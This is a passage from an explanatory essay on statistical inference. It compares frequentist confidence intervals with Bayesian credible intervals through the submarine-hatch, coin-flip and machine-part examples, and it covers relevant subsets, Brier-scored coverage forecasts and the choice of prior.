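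The distance d between the bubbles therefore affects the coverage, and we can work out by how much. Since both bubbles come from the hull, their midpoint is at most (10−d)/2 metres from the hatch, and all positions within that distance are equally probable. The span contains the hatch if the midpoint is within d/2 of it. Dividing one distance by the other gives

coverage given d = d/(10−d) if d is below 5, and 1 if d is 5 or more.

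The coverage is 5 per cent for bubbles half a metre apart and 33 per cent for bubbles 2.5 metres apart. To check that it averages to one half, we multiply it by the probability density of d, which is (10−d)/50, and find the area under the result. Below 5 metres, the product is d/50, and the area under that line from 0 to 5 is 1/4. From 5 to 10 metres, the coverage is 1, so the product is (10−d)/50, and the area is also 1/4. The two areas add up to 1/2.

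None of these figures depends on where the hatch is. The 50 per cent and the 5 per cent are both long-run frequencies, and the rescuers can see d, so they have no reason to prefer the 50 per cent figure.

### What the width of an interval shows

Many researchers treat a narrow confidence interval as a sign that they know the parameter precisely, which Morey and colleagues call the *precision fallacy*. In the submarine example, the hatch could be anywhere in a range 10−d metres long, and the length of that range is the rescuers' real uncertainty. The span is d metres wide, so it gets narrower as their uncertainty grows.

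Three other 50 per cent intervals for the hatch have the same centre as the span but different widths. The *trimmed span* leaves out the impossible positions that the span includes when d is above 5. The *fixed-width interval* extends 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint, because the midpoint is within that distance of the hatch half the time. The *middle half* is the central half of the possible range, which a Bayesian with a flat prior would also choose.

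| Interval | Width if d = 0.5 | Coverage if d = 0.5 | Width if d = 9 | Coverage if d = 9 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 0.5 m | 5% | 9 m | 100% | 3.33 m |
| Trimmed span | 0.5 m | 5% | 1 m | 100% | 2.50 m |
| Fixed-width | 2.93 m | 31% | 2.93 m | 100% | 2.93 m |
| Middle half | 4.75 m | 50% | 0.5 m | 50% | 3.33 m |

Only the middle half has the same coverage for every d, and only its width grows with the rescuers' uncertainty. By Neyman's standard, however, the trimmed span is the best of the four, since it contains any given false position least often. But the trimmed span can give the same interval for very different data. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give [1, 1.5], and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. The interval is almost certainly wrong for the first pair and certainly right for the second.

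Choosing the interval with the smallest average width would not help, because it leads to a rule much like the one that ignores the coin. The rescuers would report the whole possible range when the bubbles are more than 2.93 metres apart, and an empty interval otherwise. This rule is also right half the time, and its average width is only 2.36 metres.

The precision fallacy can also mislead people analysing ordinary data. Morey and colleagues imagine a senior researcher and a PhD student who randomly divide 50 participants into two groups of 25 and analyse one group each. The student's 95 per cent interval for the mean is 52 ± 2, and the senior researcher's is 53 ± 4. The student proposes giving her mean more weight because her interval is narrower. But the mean of all 50 participants is 52.5, which weights the two groups equally. The student's interval is narrower only because her 25 participants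 happened to vary less.

The *likelihood fallacy* is the belief that values inside the interval are more likely than those outside. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the likelihood is the same across the whole 9.5-metre range, both in the half-metre interval between them and in the nine metres outside it. When they are 9 metres apart, the interval includes 8 metres of positions where the hatch cannot be.

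The coin's interval is better, because almost every value inside it has a higher likelihood than every value outside. For seven heads in ten flips, the likelihood is 0.267 at its peak, 0.021 at the lower Clopper–Pearson limit and 0.022 at the upper one. This holds for this particular interval, but 95 per cent coverage does not guarantee it.

Morey and colleagues found the same faults in an interval that psychologists use to estimate ω², the proportion of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from differences between groups. In their example, three groups of ten people have very similar means, and software gives a 68 per cent interval of [0, 0.01]. This makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the likelihood falls away much more slowly than the narrow interval suggests. If the means are slightly more alike, the interval is empty. James Steiger, who proposed the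 method, warned that the width is a poor guide to precision when a limit is at 0. For a 95 per cent interval, that happens whenever the p-value for "no difference between the groups" is above 0.025. Morey and colleagues found many published papers that reported such intervals without comment.

### Fisher's subsets and Buehler's bets

In 1956, R. A. Fisher called a group of cases a *recognisable subset* if people can tell that a case belongs to it and the frequency within it differs from the overall frequency. "Bubbles less than a metre apart" is such a group. Fisher thought that a probability applied to a single case only if the case belonged to no recognisable subset. According to Pawitan and colleagues, he treated this as an axiom and did not work out when it holds.

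Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into a betting game. The physicist Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells it with two players. Peter calculates confidence intervals at level γ and offers bets on each of them at the matching odds, which are 19 to 1 for a 95 per cent interval. Paula sees the same data and knows nothing more about the parameter. She can bet that the interval is right, bet that it is wrong, or decline. A set C of possible data is *relevant* if, for some fixed ε above 0,

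coverage given C ≥ γ + ε for every θ, or coverage given C ≤ γ − ε for every θ.

If Paula finds such a set, she can make money in the long run whatever the true value is.

In the submarine example, Peter offers even odds on the span. Its coverage given d exceeds one half when d is more than 10/3 metres, so Paula bets on the span above that distance and against it below. She wins 80 per cent of her bets against the span and 87.5 per cent of her bets on it. Overall she wins five bets in six, wherever the submarine is.

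Cousins gives an example from particle physics, where researchers often estimate a quantity that cannot be negative, such as the rate of a rare process. Random error can still make the measurement x negative. If the standard deviation of the error is 1, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is x + 1.64. It has exactly 95 per cent coverage and comes from the most powerful one-sided test. But when x is below −1.64, the upper limit is negative, so the interval contains no possible value and Paula wins every bet against it.

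She still makes money if she bets against the interval whenever x is negative. If the true value is 0, half of all measurements are negative, and these include all of the 5 per cent for which the interval is wrong, so she wins 10 per cent of her bets. At 19 to 1, she needs to win only 5 per cent of them to break even. If the true value is above 0, she wins even more often.

*Some Counterexamples to the Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Robinson, 1975) gives more awkward cases. Cousins, drawing on Casella's review *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, reports that specialists came to agree on a fairly modest requirement. A good procedure should have no relevant subset in which coverage is always below the level, though it may have subsets in which coverage is always above it.

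One response is to report the coverage for the subset of possible samples that includes the observed one. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, gives an example with two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If they differ, the statistician reports their average, which is exactly θ. If they are the same, she subtracts 1 from the shared value, which is right half the time. The overall coverage is 75 per cent. Berger calls that figure silly once the data are in, and would report 100 per cent if the observations differ and 50 per cent if they are the same. Both percentages are frequencies over repeated samples, so this approach needs no prior.

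Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictions between subsets. We can follow Neyman and give no probability to a particular interval, or follow the Bayesians and always use all the observed data. Berger's examples show that a frequentist can sometimes do better than giving no probability, but they do not supply a general method. Buehler had already noticed that subsets can overlap, with coverage above the level in one and below it in the other. Data in both subsets then have two coverage frequencies, and there is no reason to prefer either one.

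### Even Student's t interval

A relevant subset also exists for Student's t interval, the standard interval for the mean of normally distributed measurements when their standard deviation is unknown, so the submarine and the non-negative quantity are not special cases. Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen found it in 1963 for the simplest case, a 50 per cent interval from two measurements, which is again the span between them.

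Their subset contains the pairs whose midpoint is close to 0 compared with the distance between the two measurements. They showed that the coverage for such pairs is at least 51.8 per cent, whatever the true mean and standard deviation. Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, found that the coverage is at least two-thirds if the midpoint is no further from 0 than 1.21 times the distance between the measurements.

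We can check Brown's figure by plotting each pair as a point, with its midpoint on the horizontal axis and half the distance between the measurements on the vertical axis. For normal measurements, the point is equally likely to lie in any upward direction from the true mean on the horizontal axis. The span contains the true mean if that direction is within 45 degrees of vertical, which has probability 90/180, or 50 per cent. If the true mean is 0, Brown's condition holds when the direction is within 67.5 degrees of vertical, a range of 135 degrees. The coverage given the condition is therefore 90/135, or exactly two-thirds. For any other true mean, the coverage is at least as high.

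The condition works because it picks out intervals that are wide for their position, and wide t intervals are right more often. Any other value fixed in advance would work as well as 0. Brown proved that a similar subset exists for every confidence level and every sample size of two or more. For a 95 per cent interval from two measurements, his formula gives a coverage of at least 97.4 per cent within the subset.

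In 1956, Fisher believed that recognisable subsets finally let him turn a probability about data into a probability about a parameter. According to Zabell (1992), the crucial step relied on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen later showed to be false.

The problem is much milder for people who use t intervals. In *Properties of Students t*, Robinson showed that no bet against the interval makes money for every value of the parameters, so the level can be too low but not consistently too high. Brown doubted that his result would lead to a useful new procedure.

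### Lee's forecasts

The previous debate about single intervals left open what number, if any, a frequentist should give for the chance that an interval is right. Lee suggests treating it like a weather forecast. The forecaster gives a probability q that the interval contains θ, and a referee who knows θ scores her. The Brier score is (1−q)² if the interval is right and q² if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. If the interval is right with probability p, her expected score is

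p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²,

which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*, because a forecaster can only do worse by giving any other number. If a procedure has the same coverage for every θ, its confidence level is therefore the best constant forecast.

Lee compares this with Neyman's advice to state that θ is in the interval, which he treats as a forecast of 1. For a 50 per cent interval, always forecasting 1 gives an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. At the 95 per cent level, the difference is tiny, 0.05 against 0.0475. As Lee acknowledges, Neyman did not offer his statement as a forecast, so a poor score is a weak objection to it.

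Lee also tells a story about a street performer with three cups, one of which hides the winning range of dollar amounts. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing one, and the player then wins two times in three if she switches. Lee argues that Neyman's approach would leave the player with her first choice. But she decides whether to switch before she sees any of the ranges, so Neyman could recommend switching as the rule with the higher success rate. It is harder to say what she should think once she has seen the range under her cup. Lee says that the player's chance of winning is still two-thirds, but if she knew that the performer preferred large amounts, the numbers in the range would affect that chance.

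Lee's more useful result is about forecasts that depend on the data. If the interval's coverage conditional on some feature of the data, such as d, is the same for every θ, then forecasting that conditional coverage gives the best expected score of any forecast based on the feature, whatever θ is. He tested this on the submarine example with 100,000 simulated pairs of bubbles in each of 100 settings.

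| Forecast that the interval contains the hatch | Lee's Brier score | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Coverage given the width of the trimmed span | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Coverage given the width of the span | 0.117 | 0.114 |

The exact values are averages of p(1−p) over the possible widths, where p is the coverage given the width. For the trimmed span, p is w/5 at a width of w metres, and all widths from 0 to 5 are equally probable, so the average is 1/6. For the span, the average is 1.5 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.114. Lee's figures are slightly higher, which would happen if he grouped the widths into bands.

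The trimmed span scores worse than the span, although both contain the hatch in the same cases. A trimmed width of half a metre can come from bubbles 0.5 or 9.5 metres apart, so a forecaster who sees only that width has to put the chance that the interval contains the hatch at 10 per cent. A forecaster who sees d, the distance between the bubbles, can put it at 5 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

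Morey and colleagues raise the problem of one interval inside another for the submarine too. They argue that two such intervals cannot both have a 50 per cent chance of being right unless the region between them has no chance of containing the true value. Lee replies that about 8.5 per cent of the time the fixed-width interval misses and the trimmed span is right, and that the reverse is equally common. For bubbles half a metre apart, the conditional coverages are 31 and 5 per cent, which leaves about 26 per cent for the region between the two. This removes the contradiction, but only because neither interval then has the 50 per cent chance that Morey and colleagues had objected to.

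Also, a good forecast does not improve a bad interval. When the bubbles are close together, a rescuer who follows Lee learns that the span has a 5 per cent chance of containing the hatch. She would do better to ignore the span and look at the 9.5-metre range of possible positions.

If no feature has the same conditional coverage for every θ, Lee recommends going back to the confidence level. He says this is the best forecast, before and after seeing the data, for many standard intervals, including the family that contains the t interval. Brown's subset is a counterexample. A forecaster could say two-thirds when a pair of measurements meets Brown's condition and one half otherwise. Coverage within the subset is always at least two-thirds, so her expected score is better than if she always said one half, whatever the true mean and standard deviation. If the true mean is 0, her expected score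 is 0.229 instead of 0.25.

Goutis and Casella (1992), in *Increasing the Confidence in Student's t Interval*, constructed a confidence figure for the t interval that depends on the data. This figure is always higher than the level and is a more accurate forecast of whether the interval contains the parameter. The level is still the best constant forecast, but a forecast that varies with the data can be more accurate.

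### The coin again

The flipper with seven heads would like a feature of her data that shows whether her interval is better or worse than its level, as d does for the submarine. She can't use the number of heads for this, because given seven heads, the coverage of [0.348, 0.933] is 1 if θ is in that range and 0 if it isn't, and she doesn't know which.

A less detailed feature, such as the width of the interval, does not help either. Three heads and seven heads both give a width of 0.585. Among results with that width, the interval always contains θ if θ is 0.5, contains it 97 per cent of the time if θ is 0.7, and never contains it if θ is 0.95.

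No other feature of the data picks out a group of results whose intervals have the same coverage for every coin. Every group of possible results has a smallest number of heads, and when θ is very close to 0, a result in the group almost always has that number. Its interval contains θ if the number is 0 and misses θ if it is 1 or more, so the coverage within the group approaches 1 or 0 as θ approaches 0. If the coverage were the same for every coin, it would therefore always be 1 or always be 0, but no interval contains every θ between 0 and 1, and none misses every θ.

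Lee's proof that the level is the best constant forecast does not apply here either, because it assumes that the overall coverage is the same for every θ. For ten flips, the Clopper–Pearson coverage is lowest, at about 96.1 per cent, when θ is just below 0.348 or just above 0.652. Always forecasting 96 per cent would therefore score slightly better than always forecasting 95, whatever the coin. The best constant forecast depends on θ, which the flipper doesn't know, so the flipper is left with Neyman's "at least 95 per cent".

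Lee's assumption does hold for Stevens's randomised interval, whose coverage is exactly 95 per cent. But that interval is occasionally empty. An empty interval obviously can't contain the parameter, so Paula could bet against it whenever one came up and never lose.

She has no such opportunity with the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose she bets against [0.555, 0.997] whenever a coin gives nine heads. She wins every time if the coin is fair and loses every time if θ is 0.8. Averaging her winnings over a flat prior shows that no other choice of results makes her a winner for every θ either. She could make money by always betting at 19 to 1 that the interval is right, because its coverage is above 95 per cent for every coin. The interval therefore meets the specialists' modest requirement, and its only consistent fault is that it is too cautious.

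Meeting that requirement does not make 95 per cent the probability that the interval from seven heads contains θ. Pawitan and colleagues also use a betting game for their stricter test, which requires that no feature of the data improve on the level. In their version, Paula can resell her bet in a market of well-informed players, so she can make a guaranteed profit from a single interval without waiting for the long run. They prove that some intervals pass, provided the data are continuous and the interval uses all the information in the likelihood. They exclude counts from the exact theorem because the coverage of a count-based interval never matches its chosen level for every θ. The theorem also does not cover the t interval, because the standard deviation is a second unknown.

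These examples don't contradict Neyman's position, since he never claimed that the level applied to a single interval. But they do weaken the case for his way of choosing between procedures, which selects the trimmed span even though the rescuers can often see that it is almost certainly wrong. Morey and colleagues are right that coverage alone doesn't guarantee a sensible width or a sensible set of values, though the coin's interval happens to have both. Lee is right that a frequentist can sometimes give a better number than the level, but he admits the condition for this will fail in most real problems.

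Bickel defends using the level as a practical approximation to the confidence one should have after seeing the data, because recognisable subsets are everywhere and time for analysis is limited. That is reasonable for a t interval, where the error is usually small and on the safe side. It is harder to defend for a single result from ten flips, because that result always gives the same interval, which contains θ for some coins and not for others. A forecast tailored to seven heads would improve the flipper's score for some values of θ and worsen it for others. As Lee notes, choosing between such forecasts requires something Neyman's theory does not provide, such as a prior distribution for θ.

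## Bayesian credible intervals for the same coin

The flipper can combine a prior distribution for θ with her seven heads to calculate the probability that θ lies in any given range. A range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing θ is a 95 per cent *credible interval*. People who misread a confidence interval usually want this kind of statement, but it depends on the prior.

### Adding heads and tails to the prior

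The most convenient priors for a coin are the beta distributions. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a+b). If a and b are both 1, the density is the same everywhere from 0 to 1. According to Sosa and colleagues, Pierre Simon Laplace introduced uniform priors like this one to represent ignorance.

By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is proportional to θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k):

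θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) × θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) = θ^(a+k−1) (1−θ)^(b+n−k−1).

The result has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is Beta(a+k, b+n−k). The flipper adds her heads to a and her tails to b. Statisticians call a family of priors *conjugate* if updating always gives another member of the family. The flipper gets the same posterior whether she updates after each flip or once at the end, and whether she planned ten flips or meant to stop at the third tail.

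With a uniform prior, seven heads in ten flips give a Beta(8, 4) posterior, whose density is 1,320 θ^7 (1−θ)^3. This is the likelihood curve rescaled so that the area under it is 1. Its peak is at 0.7 and its mean is 8/12, or 0.667. The posterior has 2.5 per cent of its probability below 0.390 and 2.5 per cent above 0.891, so the 95 per cent credible interval is [0.390, 0.891].

Under the same posterior, θ exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.887 and lies within 0.05 of 0.5 with probability 0.13. The probability that her next flip lands heads is the posterior mean, 0.667. Given seven heads and a uniform prior, θ lies in the Clopper–Pearson interval, from 0.348 to 0.933, with probability 0.984.

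A confidence procedure gives her no such probabilities. She can state them here because she started with a probability for every value of θ, and they hold only if she accepts that prior and the binomial model. If the coin came from a population in which every θ is equally common, 95 per cent of the coins that give seven heads would have a θ between 0.390 and 0.891, so the 0.95 would also be a frequency. Otherwise it is a degree of belief. The lecture slides *Introduction to Bayesian inference* describe a Bayesian 95 per cent as the strength of the reasoning from the model and the observed data to the conclusion.

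### Equal tails or highest density

Many different ranges hold 95 per cent of the posterior. The *equal-tailed* interval, here [0.390, 0.891], leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end. The *highest-density* interval contains the values of θ with the highest posterior density. For a posterior with a single peak, Dalitz defines it as the interval that holds 95 per cent of the probability and has the same density at both limits. For Beta(8, 4) this gives [0.412, 0.907], which is slightly shorter than the equal-tailed interval.

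The choice between an equal-tailed and a highest-density interval matters most when all the flips come out the same. After ten heads, the uniform prior gives Beta(11, 1), whose density rises all the way to θ = 1. The equal-tailed interval is [0.715, 0.998], which leaves out the values with the highest density. The highest-density interval is [0.762, 1].

One advantage of the equal-tailed interval is that it does not depend on how we express θ. Suppose the flipper finds her interval for the logarithm of the odds, θ/(1−θ), and then converts the limits back to θ. For seven heads, the equal-tailed interval is still [0.390, 0.891], but the highest-density interval becomes [0.380, 0.886], because taking the logarithm of the odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others and so changes where the density is highest.

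### How much the prior matters

The posterior mean, (a+k)/(a+b+n), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads. The data have weight n/(a+b+n), so a and b act like counts of heads and tails from earlier flips. For Beta(50, 50), ten new flips have a weight of 9 per cent and a thousand have 91 per cent.

| Prior | Interval after 7 heads in 10 | Probability that θ > 0.5 after 7 in 10 | Interval after 700 heads in 1,000 |
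|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.671 to 0.728 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.654 to 0.709 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.52 | 0.509 to 0.528 |
| Half on exactly 0.5, half uniform | 0.445 to 0.859 | 0.39 | 0.671 to 0.728 |

With ten flips, the prior largely determines the answer. If seven land heads, someone with the Beta(50, 50) prior hardly changes her mind, while someone with the uniform prior gives odds of almost eight to one that the coin favours heads.

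The last prior in the table treats exact fairness as a serious possibility. It gives a probability of one half to θ = 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly. A fair coin gives seven heads with probability 0.117. If θ is uniform, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so seven heads has a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is therefore

0.117 / (0.117 + 0.091) = 0.56.

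Seven heads in ten flips slightly raises the probability that the coin is fair. Some biased coins are more likely than a fair one to give this result, but the uniform half of the prior also includes many coins that would hardly ever give it.

After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the probability that the coin is fair falls below 10^−34, and the interval matches the one from the uniform prior. The Beta(5000, 5000) prior puts so little probability on a large bias that it still gives [0.509, 0.528], far below the observed share of 0.7. Under that prior, 700 heads would be almost impossible, so someone who held it should suspect the prior or the flipping rather than report this interval.

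### What the physics of tossing suggests

Such a concentrated prior can still be reasonable. In *You Can Load a Die, But You Can't Bias a Coin*, Gelman and Nolan (2002) argue that weighting a coin has almost no effect if somebody catches it in the hand. A coin in the air keeps its angular momentum, so it turns at a nearly constant rate and spends about half the time with heads facing up. Making one side heavier moves the axis of rotation but doesn't change that share. According to Physics Today's *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, a coin spinning end over end about a diameter can take only orientations that lie on a circle.

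A newspaper illustrated Bayesian statistics with the example of a friend who gets nine heads in ten flips and might have a weighted coin. Gelman (2014) objected in *No, I didn't say that!* that no such coin exists, although a practised person can throw any coin so that it usually lands heads. On this view, a run of heads from an ordinary coin is stronger evidence about the thrower than about the coin.

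The argument needs a correction for coins that wobble. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that the direction a wobbling coin faces traces a circle that usually lies more towards the starting side. Choosing the starting side at random cancels the effect.

Bartoš and colleagues used a Beta(5000, 5000) prior for the probability of heads, because they expected any bias towards heads to be very small. This prior puts 95 per cent of its probability between 0.490 and 0.510. The results of their 350,757 flips were about six times as probable if heads and tails were equally likely as they were under this prior.

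The physics gives less guidance for a bent coin. The blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2017) reports an experiment with coins bent to different degrees, each flipped 100 times onto a soft mat. The most sharply bent coins clearly did not land heads half the time. So if the flipper's coin is bent and nobody has studied it, a wide prior makes more sense than one concentrated near 0.5.

### Why large samples bring the intervals together

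For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the uniform prior and the Clopper–Pearson procedure give the same interval to three decimals, [0.671, 0.728]. As the number of flips grows, the likelihood concentrates within a few standard errors of k/n and approaches the shape of a normal curve. Over that range, a smooth prior is almost constant, so it cancels when we normalize the posterior. The credible interval is then approximately the Wald interval, which the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also approach. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which requires, among other things, that the prior have a smooth, positive density around the true value.

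Bartoš and colleagues relied on this agreement. Their intervals for individual flippers, such as [0.582, 0.619] for the person with the strongest tendency, are credible intervals from uniform priors. They describe these as "virtually identical" to frequentist confidence intervals, given the thousands of flips per person.

The prior with half its probability on exactly 0.5 is not smooth, and even in a large sample it can lead to a very different conclusion from a confidence interval. If 532 of 1,000 flips land heads, the p-value for fairness is 0.046, and the Clopper–Pearson interval just excludes 0.5. But the probability of exactly 532 heads is 0.0033 for a fair coin and 1/1,001 if θ is uniform, so the posterior probability of fairness is 0.77.

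Critics cite results like this to argue that p-values exaggerate the evidence against a hypothesis. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies in *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (Error Statistics, 2020) that these critics usually assume a lump of prior probability on the hypothesis and then judge the p-value by the resulting posterior. The disagreement comes mostly from the lump, since with a uniform prior alone, the credible interval for 532 heads also excludes 0.5. The lump is easier to defend for an ordinary coin than for, say, the effect of a drug.

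### Right on average over the prior

A confidence procedure fixes θ and averages over the possible numbers of heads, whereas a credible interval fixes the number of heads and averages over θ. If someone repeatedly draws a coin from the prior, flips it ten times and calculates the credible interval, 95 per cent of the intervals will contain θ. This also holds separately for the coins that give seven heads, those that give ten, and so on. The Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't have this property, as the count with two-headed coins showed, but its coverage is at least 95 per cent for every θ.

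The credible interval has no such guarantee for each θ. With the uniform prior and equal tails, the interval after ten heads has an upper limit of 0.998. A two-headed coin has θ = 1 and always gives ten heads, so the interval never contains its θ. More flips do not help, because the upper limit after any unbroken run of heads is still below 1. Coverage still averages 95 per cent over the prior, because the uniform prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly 1. But that prior is unsuitable for anyone who thinks two-headed coins are a real possibility.

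A common alternative is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With seven heads in ten flips, the posterior is Beta(7.5, 3.5) and the equal-tailed interval is [0.394, 0.907]. After ten heads, the upper limit would be 0.99995, but Brown and colleagues set it to 1 so that the interval includes the true value for a two-headed coin. The table uses their version and shows the frequentist coverage of both intervals for ten flips.

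| θ | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.6 | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.78 | 95.2% | 86.9% |
| 0.8 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.9 | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.95 | 91.4% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The coverage of the Jeffreys interval is usually close to 95 per cent, but it drops to about 87 per cent when θ is between 0.777 and 0.782. In that range, the interval for five heads ends below θ and the interval for ten heads starts above it. Thulin found a similar pattern for 25 flips, with coverage much like the Wilson interval's except for one large dip.

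These figures are good for a method that does not guarantee coverage at each value of θ. They also mean that a Bayesian who wants to know how her intervals perform for a particular coin has to do the same coverage calculation as a frequentist.

### The priors behind the Clopper–Pearson limits

The Clopper–Pearson limits for seven heads are also posterior limits, but from two different posteriors. The lower limit is the 2.5 per cent point of Beta(7, 4), the posterior from a Beta(0, 1) prior. The upper limit is the 97.5 per cent point of Beta(8, 3), the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior.

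Neither prior is a proper distribution, because the area under its density is infinite. Beta(0, 1) has density proportional to 1/θ, which favours low values of θ, and Beta(1, 0) has density proportional to 1/(1−θ), which favours high ones. The lower limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval therefore comes from a prior that favours tails, and the upper limit comes from a prior that favours heads.

This explains why the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the usual credible intervals. Increasing the first parameter of a beta distribution shifts its probability toward 1, and increasing the second shifts it toward 0. The uniform posterior, Beta(8, 4), and the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(7.5, 3.5), therefore both lie between Beta(7, 4) and Beta(8, 3). The same ordering holds for any number of heads, so their equal-tailed intervals are always inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

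The same connection holds for p-values. The one-sided p-value against a fair coin, 0.172, equals the probability that θ is below 0.5 under Beta(7, 4). Under the uniform prior, that probability is 0.113. So a one-sided p-value can have the same value as a posterior probability, but few people would choose the prior that makes them equal.

### Is the prior arbitrary?

Dalitz calls the need for a prior a "fundamental deficiency" of the highest-density interval, because the choice is arbitrary. People typically choose a constant prior to express that they know nothing about θ, which he says is rarely realistic. He adds that the resulting interval can still have good coverage.

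A uniform prior on θ is also not uniform on other scales, such as θ², the probability that two flips in a row both land heads. A uniform prior on θ gives a 50 per cent probability that θ² is below 0.25, whereas a uniform prior on θ² gives 25 per cent. The flipper cannot have a uniform prior on both, so knowing nothing about the coin does not determine which prior she should use.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale. For the coin, the prior density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), the reciprocal of the standard error for a single flip. If we stretch part of the scale, the standard error there grows by the same factor as the distances between values, so the probability in any range stays the same. Its drawback is that it gives a different prior if the flipper plans to stop at her third tail instead of after a fixed number of flips.

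For seven heads in ten, the choice among such vague priors makes little difference. The uniform prior gives [0.390, 0.891], the Jeffreys prior gives [0.394, 0.907], and a prior that is flat in the log-odds, Beta(0, 0), gives [0.400, 0.925]. The limits differ by at most 0.034, and the intervals are all about 0.5 wide. The choice matters more in extreme cases. After ten heads in ten, the prior that is flat in the log-odds gives no interval, because the area under the posterior is infinite.

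The intervals differ much more between vague and concentrated priors, but Bayesians can reply that the flipper states her assumptions openly by choosing a prior. She can show how the answer changes under other priors, as the table above does, or publish her counts so that readers can apply their own priors. A frequentist analysis also makes assumptions, such as the independence of the flips. But a wrong model can distort both kinds of interval, and only the credible interval also needs a prior.

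Leaving out prior knowledge can be a mistake too. Gelman (2017) writes in *How to interpret confidence intervals?* that a confidence interval has the usual Bayesian interpretation only with a flat prior, and that such a prior makes no sense in many settings. His example is an estimate that an early childhood programme raised adult earnings by 42 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 82 per cent. With a flat prior, the true effect is as likely to be above 42 per cent as below it, but most people would think so large an effect implausible before seeing the data.

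Bayesians disagree about how to answer these objections. In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008) wrote as an imaginary opponent with two fundamental complaints. The first is that people present Bayesian methods as an automatic inference engine, which makes experienced researchers suspicious. The second is that the methods are subjective. A standard prior is less open to the charge of subjectivity but more open to the charge of being automatic, and a prior built from knowledge of the particular coin has the opposite problem.

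### Jaynes's machine parts

The physicist E. T. Jaynes compared frequentist and Bayesian methods on six common problems in *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (1976) and concluded that the Bayesian results were the same or better every time. In his best-known example, a chemical protects a machine part from failure for θ hours. Once the chemical runs out, the part lasts for a further random time, exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Three parts fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, and the engineer wants a 90 per cent interval for θ.

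One part failed after 12 hours, so θ cannot be more than 12. But a natural confidence interval starts from the average failure time, which is 14 hours. Parts fail one hour after θ on average, so the estimate of θ is 13. The shortest 90 per cent interval based on the average runs from roughly 12.15 to 13.85 hours, which contains only impossible values because all of them are above 12.

Bowen (2023), in *How long will my machine last?*, works through the Bayesian solution. For each failure time t, the density is e^(θ−t) if θ is below t and zero otherwise. Multiplying the three densities gives a function proportional to e^(3θ) for values of θ up to 12. With a flat prior, the posterior density is

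3 e^(3(θ−12)) for θ ≤ 12.

The posterior density is highest at 12, so the shortest 90% credible interval ends there. Its lower limit L solves 1 − e^(3(L−12)) = 0.9, which gives the interval [11.23, 12].

The confidence interval based on the average contains θ in 90 per cent of repeated samples. About 2.7 per cent of samples give an interval that lies entirely in the impossible region, and these are part of the 10 per cent that miss θ. In these cases, as with the submarine, the engineer can see from the data that the interval is wrong.

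Frequentists reply that the average was the wrong statistic to use. The time of the first failure contains all the information about θ in these data, because the likelihood depends on θ only through it. The time from θ to the first of three failures is less than x hours with probability 1 − e^(−3x), which equals 0.9 when x is 0.77. An engineer who always states that θ lies within the 0.77 hours before the first failure is therefore right 90 per cent of the time, whatever θ is. For these data, her confidence interval is [11.23, 12], the same as the Bayesian interval.

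This is a good defence of confidence intervals, but Jaynes is still partly right. The engineer could not tell from the 90 per cent level that she should not use the average. She had to notice that the first failure was more informative, whereas the Bayesian calculation used it automatically. Jaynes also proved that, for a parameter that shifts the whole distribution of the data, like θ here, or one that stretches it, the Bayesian interval is the best confidence interval by a refinement of the frequentists' own standard.

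The coin's θ is neither kind, because changing it alters the shape of the distribution of heads as well as its position. Dennis Lindley showed in 1958 that Bayesian and confidence results can differ outside such special models, as Fraser recalls in *Is Bayes posterior just quick and dirty confidence?*. For ten flips they have to differ, because no interval without added randomness can have exactly 95 per cent coverage for every θ.

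By Neyman's standard, a badly placed prior can easily make the credible interval do worse than the confidence interval, although Jaynes wrote that nobody had yet produced such an example. With the Beta(50, 50) prior, even ten heads in ten flips give an upper limit of only about 0.64. If the coin has θ = 0.7, the flipper's 95 per cent credible interval therefore never contains θ, while the Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 98.9 per cent of the time. A Bayesian can reply that coins with θ = 0.7 are extremely rare if the prior is right. But the flipper may not know whether it is right, and Rubin, in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, considers it essentially impossible in practice to get Bayesian coverage that is accurate no matter what generated the data.

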